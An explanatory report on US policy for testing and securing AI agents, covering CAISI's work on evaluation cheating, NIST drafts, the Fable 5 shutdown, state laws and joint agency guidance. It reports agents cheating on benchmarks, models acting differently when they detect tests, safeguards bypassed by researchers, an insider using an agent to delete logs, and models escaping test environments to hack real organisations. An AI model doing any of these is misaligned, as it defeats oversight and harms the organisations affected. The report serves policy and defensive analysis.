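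Cutting off the internet prevents much of this, but real attackers have internet access. CAISI accepted that full internet access may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI chose to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in cyber tests install software packages and visit an approved list of sites.

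CAISI also rewrote its instructions to the agents, some of which had been too loose and others too strict. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up further details of the flaw, although human researchers normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rules let agents do this but still forbid them to look for ready-made exploits. An agent that crashes the server without using the specified flaw now fails. In a misuse evaluation, overly strict rules deserve as much attention as cheating because they make a dangerous agent look less capable.

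CAISI recommends catching the remaining cheating by having AI models review the transcripts and people check what the models flag. Its own AI reviewers worked better when they were given the intended solution and told whether the agent had succeeded. To avoid missing rare behaviour, CAISI first had the reviewers flag too much, then removed the false alarms. It also combined the verdicts of several models.

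It also urged evaluators to publish transcripts, or at least their test settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts others had posted. Without this information, two organisations could easily publish incompatible scores for the same agent and not know why.

### Draft guidance on automated benchmarks

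CAISI's first general guide to running such tests is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software can score. The draft covers agents as well as language models, and its three parts explain how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

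Comments closed on 31 March 2026. As of early December, the January draft is still the latest known version. It is voluntary, and NIST may still change it.

Evaluators abroad already use AI 800-2 as a reference. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which the international network of AI institutes published in July, does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other works for advice on scaffolds, agent reliability and sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which evaluators run agents.

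CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and are most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. In a misuse assessment, they suit the cheap early screening that AI 800-1 recommends. They cannot show how much an agent helps a particular person, because no one takes part in the test. A fixed benchmark also cannot adapt to the system under test, as the red team did in January 2025.

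Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws NIST's attention to its researchers' findings on how reliable agents are. A company that uses an agent to pay its invoices needs it to work nearly every time. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten could be useless to that company but still valuable to an attacker who can try again.

A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with statistical uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST demonstrated its method on 22 models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. It is less clear whether the method works as well on long agent tasks, where runs are expensive and therefore few.

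### The request for information and the standards initiative

The clearest statement of the change in emphasis is in a notice of 8 January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI used it to ask companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. It limited the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and named three groups of risk:

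- attacks on the model, through tampered training data or through hostile material that it reads in use
- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model
- harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has compromised, for example because it pursues the wrong objective

The third group overlaps with what NIST and its partner agencies called control incidents nine months later. None of the three groups covers a user who gives an agent a criminal task, and CAISI said it did not want feedback on "the misuse of AI agent systems to carry out cyberattacks". For that subject it cited AI 800-1, which it described as guidance on risks that include the use of agents in offensive cyber operations. NIST had published the second draft of AI 800-1 a year earlier and had still not finalized the document.

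The exclusion made practical sense because the centre already had a draft on misuse, and a narrower request was likely to bring more specific answers. CAISI also had an economic motive, as it warned that insecure agents could slow adoption and so reduce the gains in competitiveness it expected for the United States. Companies that worry a stranger might take over their agents may well put off buying them, but they have less commercial reason to worry about what a criminal does with someone else's.

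Even so, several of the questions are relevant to misuse. CAISI asked what documentation developers should give to companies that build agents on their models, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses. It asked how to restrict an agent's access, monitor what it does and reverse its unwanted actions. It also asked about threats specific to multi-agent systems, a subject the misuse draft had left out.

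CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative before the 9 March deadline for answers. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, lists the initiative's three lines of work: support for industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, dates the launch to 17 February and presents it as part of an effort to put agents at the centre of American technological dominance.

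The initiative places no duties on companies, but its results could still affect them indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part before the standards begin to influence government purchasing and supervisors' decisions.

Work on agent identity may turn out to be the most relevant to misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and how systems check what they are allowed to do. If a bank's computers could tie each agent to an accountable person, investigators could trace fraud more easily. Attackers who use stolen accounts would remain hard to trace, because the agent would appear to belong to someone else.

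CAISI published a summary of the responses in May as NIST AI 800-5. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security worries hold back adoption. They also broadly agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

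This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the respondents chose to take part and CAISI had asked them directly whether security problems were a barrier to adoption. CAISI had also told them to leave out cyber misuse, so the summary doesn't show how seriously they take it. Some respondents still raised wider dangers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, for example, recommended more research on agents that recognise when someone is testing them. Misuse evaluators have the same worry, since a model that refuses more requests when it detects a test will make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

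### The draft taxonomy of November 2026

The newest of these documents is SP 2400-102, the draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which NIST published on 9 November 2026 and opened for comment until 18 December. Hamin and co-authors from NIST, the UK AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and the company ElevenLabs classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and highlighted a new index of them. The draft is meant to supply common terms for later standards, so it contains more definitions and countermeasures than test procedures.

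This scheme covers misuse only narrowly. The draft's keywords include "abuse", alongside data poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches. In the 2025 edition, Hamin and co-authors used the term "misuse enablement" for the goal of getting round the restrictions a model's owner has placed on its use. Misuse in this sense is an attack on the AI system. The classification does not cover the victim of the resulting fraud or break-in. It also does not cover a criminal whose agent never refuses, because he has no restriction to get round.

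A red team can use such a taxonomy to check whether it has tried all the known ways of defeating a safeguard and to describe its attacks in terms other teams will understand. It needs other methods to estimate how much harm a successful attack would cause.

### How much of this helps with deliberate misuse?

The methods transfer to misuse evaluations better than the results do. Writing fresh attacks for each model, testing them on held-back tasks, repeating them and reading the transcripts would improve an evaluation of misuse as much as one of hijacking. The formula for repeated attempts also helps to show the value of monitoring. If a malicious user has a 10% chance of getting past an agent's refusals on each attempt, he has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, but a 27% chance if the provider closes his account after three. To measure this effect, an evaluator would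 need to test the monitoring and the refusals together, and also consider how easily the user could open another account.

The hijacking rates are weak evidence of misuse potential, because a hijacker has to slip an instruction past an agent that is working for someone else, whereas a malicious user can instruct the agent openly, choose the scaffold and divide a task into innocent-looking parts. Resistance to hijacking may even help a malicious user. Defenders can plant misleading text in their networks to confuse an intruder's agent, and an agent that ignores such text will work more reliably for the intruder.

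AI 800-1 is still NIST's fullest text on estimating marginal risk. Of the newer publications, the November draft on uplift studies comes closest to providing a way to estimate it, while the hijacking tests, the cheating research and the consultation do not provide one.

CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has continued to test models for misuse, though most of its new public advice on agents deals with their security. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's evaluations of agent security separately from its national security evaluations, which test for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. Some of the misuse work is public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark published in October to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

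NIST has also begun to treat misuse as something organisations must respond to. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, counts harm from misuse among AI incidents. It also lists future work, including clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for responding.

CAISI's hijacking tests involved single agents, but attackers have used more than one at a time. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from Congress's auditors, describes a case from June in which attackers used several agents to develop malicious software that security products would miss. The agents searched published security research for new techniques, tried them in test environments and reported the results.

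## How does the US government test frontier models itself, and how much of this is public?

The US government tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in two ways. CAISI's published methods are mostly about agent security, but it also tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency has been separately responsible for judging which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark. Developers take part in both voluntarily, and few of the results are public.

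### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

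CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

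Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. This lets evaluators measure what an attacker would gain by bypassing those safeguards, which outsiders with only the public product can't do.

CAISI also gets help from agencies with weapons expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* introduced the taskforce in November 2024. Its first members included the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They run joint red-teaming exercises and risk assessments in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The 2026 agreements also support testing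 in classified settings. Companies often lack the secret information they would need to test for weapons risks, as the 2025 misuse draft acknowledged, and the taskforce and agreements ease that problem.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement of this figure did not list the evaluations or give their results. CAISI has published a few, including a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the UK institute in December 2024 and a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It is fair to keep others confidential, since a full report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets and the model's most dangerous capabilities. But this secrecy means outsiders usually can't tell what CAISI found or whether the developer changed anything as a result. CAISI can't require changes, and NIST describes the aim as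 "voluntary product improvements".

The centre is also small. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts the centre's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little to assess models systematically. It calls for at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, has also called for. In October, Reuters reported that officials from the centre were to move to the White House.

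### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives security agencies the main roles.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting White House officials and NIST |
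| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The director of the NSA, consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others |
| Select trusted partners for early access | Developers and the government together |
| Prosecute criminals who use AI to break into computers | The Attorney General |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. These partners are meant to use their early access to secure critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

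The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often describe it. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, about two months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum for either period, so a developer could offer the government only five days.

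The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and a developer that declines to take part does not violate the order.

The benchmark also covers less than a full misuse evaluation would. It measures cyber capability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology would not meet the threshold, though CAISI might test it under its own agreement. A capability threshold also doesn't show marginal risk or how well a model's safeguards work. The order refers to testing models but doesn't specify what scaffold the NSA should use. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA tests models as agents.

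The order's section on crime does cover AI agents. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. It specifically includes people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use the data for a crime. The section creates no new offence. Prosecution also comes after the harm and is of limited use against attackers abroad, such as the state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

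### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to require Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic, which reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

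The government acted because Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 carry out cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Sexton cites, reported that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials had set off the crackdown. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

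Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. This was an argument about marginal risk. Amazon's finding was good evidence that someone could get round the safeguards, but not of how much an attacker would gain. The government may have had evidence of that, but it disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument. Its later report of no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos is consistent with its account but relies on its own monitoring.

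Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the settlement's terms in the letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would be available only to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, which the Atlantic Council complains left the next company without clear guidance. It also argues that export controls were a poor fit because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas this order cut a whole class of users off from a general-purpose service.

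Politics also complicates the case. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were in litigation. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about an OpenAI model the same way. Outsiders can't tell, because the government has published neither the evidence it relied on nor the standard it applied.

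The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, though it went more smoothly. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

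### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed it was final but given no details of its contents.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House chose not to publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 5 August, a day after officials met technology companies to discuss the plan, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

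Whether that exemption makes sense depends on how the framework defines "lower-cost" and "open". Cheap models may fall well below the NSA's threshold anyway, so exempting them could save time. But a government would most want to test capable open-weight models before release, because developers can't recall them afterwards. A model's price also doesn't reliably indicate how well it can attack a network.

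Pressure to publish the text grew in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported the request and said that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its releases around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess what they require. The text was still unavailable on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

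*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished. Basic matters were also unclear, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that joins can still share models with other governments. No public text is known as of early December 2026. It is also unclear how the NSA's process fits with CAISI's agreements, for example whether a developer that has already given CAISI a model would need a second round of tests.

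### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The government turned to company controls on 29 September, after several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

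The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
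3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure resembles how large companies check their financial accounts, and it could reveal when a developer neglects its own safety procedures. It is less useful for comparing models because the commitment sets no capability threshold or test method. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is very permissive. The commitment also covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, which leaves out most businesses that build or run agents.

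The signers also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirement and mentions no penalty.

Participants at the signing described the pact differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also told reporters it was a start. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

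### The dispute over secrecy and control

Trump's case for a voluntary system is mainly economic. In the order, he said the US leads in AI partly because it has refused to burden the industry with regulation. In September he added that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, FBI and CIA could deal with people who misuse them. Speed also favours a voluntary system. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release frontier models every few months. The agencies finished the voluntary framework in about 60 days.

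The order doesn't say why the benchmark is classified, but two reasons are plausible. Developers could train their models to do well on a public test, and CAISI's own research on cheating shows how easily published answers distort a score. A good test of offensive hacking might also teach attackers something, especially if it draws on what the NSA knows. These are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but much weaker reasons to withhold the framework, which isn't classified, or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Atlantic Council similarly argues that technical details may need to stay secret, but that the criteria that expose a company to restrictions should be public.

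The sharpest criticism is that the scheme amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, where Conner is vice president for technology policy, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The licensing claim overstates the government's legal power, since a developer needs no permission to release a model in the United States. In practice, though, the government had just shown that it could force a company to withdraw a model within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request. Both cases date from the same month, before the framework was final, so they are weak evidence of how it has worked since.

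The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

Another objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Mingyan Liu raises this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Department of Defense,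 which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. No public criteria exist at present, and early access to a powerful model is valuable. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration granting access to its own party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other party's.

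Supporters of mandatory vetting argue that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern in July, and added that the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks. Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before they reach the public. He would have either a larger CAISI or government-licensed private auditors vet AI. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but would leave release decisions open to political interference. That risk would be lower with private auditors, although the developers would be paying them.

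The Fable 5 episode also makes voluntary testing harder, because a company has a reason to tell CAISI less if what it discloses can lead to an order to shut down its product. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer. Under its proposal, CAISI would be in charge of evaluations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Emergency orders would go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Mandatory testing would also weaken the incentive to withhold information, because developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to take part.

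### What US law requires

No known federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for misuse before releasing it. The closest binding duties come from two states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

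| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
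| Start | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |

These laws make a developer's promises enforceable. California can fine a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it, but the company writes the framework and chooses its thresholds. A developer doesn't need either state's approval to release a model.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much ordinary misuse of agents. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In the espionage campaign of 2025, people intervened at several critical decision points, so a similar attack might not qualify even if it met the damage threshold.

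The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have imposed a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026 no known act of Congress overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

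Lawsuits may put more immediate pressure on developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in California after its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Although this was a control incident, a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions could also affect misuse cases.

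The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. Licensed private auditors would check developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton points out that the bill still doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough for the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment.

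Neither bill is known to have become law. When the companies signed the Joint Commitment at the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete.

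## What do security agencies ask of those who run or test agents?

US law leaves most companies free to decide how they test and run AI agents, so much of the practical advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026, agencies from five countries published voluntary guidance for organisations adopting agents. In October, NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test the most capable agents.

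### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) was written by six agencies: the directorate's cyber security centre, CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

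The agencies mainly advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. But the agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Much of their detailed advice, such as how to approve high-impact actions, makes more sense for organisations that have gone beyond low-risk tasks.

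The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and a customer support agent keeps acting on old permissions |
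| Behaviour | An agent acts in harmful or unexpected ways, with or without someone manipulating it | An insider gets an update agent to delete security logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents produce a wrong payment or record, and scattered logs hide the reason |

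The categories overlap, since the first two scenarios both begin with an attacker taking over a third-party component. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting risks to assess than for classifying incidents.

The insider scenario is the guidance's clearest case of deliberate misuse. An organisation gives an agent wide access to its files so that the agent can install software updates. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with more rights to act for them.

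The system checks whether the agent is allowed to take an action, but not whether the person instructing it is. An evaluator who tested only whether the agent refuses malicious requests could easily miss this problem, because the request looks like routine maintenance. Any estimate of an agent's potential for misuse therefore has to account for its permissions as well as the model.

### Identity and permissions

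The agencies advise giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that agents don't share credentials. They also advise organisations to keep a register of approved agents and their roles, and to have their systems block any agent that isn't on it. They recommend that staff regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, because some agents can create others to handle parts of a task.

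Each agent should have only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the task is done. The system should check permissions at every request, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own. Under these rules, an agent repairing a failed software build could read the build log and edit the relevant code until the repair was done, but couldn't open the customer database.

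These limits work whatever the user intends. A dishonest employee can't use the agent to send customers false bank details if the agent can't reach the customer list or send mail outside the company. Separate identities also make it easier to trace who did what, although the agencies warn that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves log entries that look legitimate. None of these measures restrain a criminal who sets up his own agent, because he decides what it can do.

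### Human approval

The agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions require human approval. They suggest rating each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before any deletion happens, which would have stopped the insider in their scenario.

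Applied to an invented office agent, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Impact | Reversible? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last night's build log | Low | Nothing to reverse | Record the action |
| Change code in a test copy | Low | Yes | Review afterwards |
| Email all customers new bank details | High | No | A person approves first |
| Delete security logs | High | No | Hold until a person has reviewed the request |

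If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to read, a supervisor would spend 100 minutes a day on them and would probably start approving without reading. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is a good reason to keep the list of actions that need approval short. Approval also can't prevent misuse if a dishonest employee can approve their own requests, so a second person has to do it.

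### Assessing an agent before use

The agencies' brief advice on evaluation resembles the 2025 misuse draft in several ways. They advise evaluators to base scenarios on realistic threats and to try to bring out everything the agent can do, for example by sampling several responses and keeping the best. Evaluators should repeat the tests with different tools and degrees of autonomy, and with and without other agents present. They should also red-team the agent in a sandbox before deploying it. The agencies include red-teaming with several agents, which the misuse draft leaves out.

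This advice is mainly for the organisations that build and sell agents, though deployers can use it when choosing one. Deployers should model the threats to their own systems, then introduce the agent in phases. The agent should start with little access and autonomy, which deployers then expand or reduce depending on how it does in evaluations. Once it is running, they should regularly test whether it can get round its guardrails, monitors and approval process.

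Phasing makes sense because the agencies have little confidence in the tests and describe many evaluation methods as still evolving. Test results can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say these limits can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation. Until methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

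Testing is still worthwhile under those conditions, because it can reveal a fault even when it can't show that there are none. But the guidance has no pass mark, no recommended number of attempts and no method for estimating marginal risk. A deployer worried about misuse may learn more by listing everything the agent can reach and assuming that a determined insider could get the agent to use all of it. This gives an upper limit on the harm, and the deployer can lower that limit by removing some of the agent's access.

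### Why the October practices appeared

Tests of AI agents began to cause harm in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In July, a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute also acted against a real software project. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted.

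Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. That is speculation, but it reflects badly on the monitoring that insiders couldn't rule it out.

In mid-October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). According to Johnson, it is the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models. It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards are a particular concern.

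Misuse evaluations often use such models. In a cyber evaluation, evaluators may run the most effective attacker they can build, so a mistake in the test environment can do real damage.

### Five stages and ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour<br>4. Test and protect the monitoring |
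| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Check and tighten containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Publish information about the incident |

For the first practice, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, on single-use infrastructure where possible. Any necessary network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, ideally to an approved list of destinations. Evaluators should state the task's limits in the agent's instructions, but also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Evaluators need a way to stop an agent quickly, and should pay particular attention to anything that would let it copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

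The agencies want both people and AI systems to red-team these controls before anyone relies on them. They would let AI systems do this only where an action outside the task couldn't harm critical systems.

CAISI uses an approved list of sites in its own cyber tests, which is consistent with the October advice. Strict limits on network access make a test less realistic, so an evaluator who follows that advice may slightly underestimate what the agent can do, and could allow for this when reporting the result.

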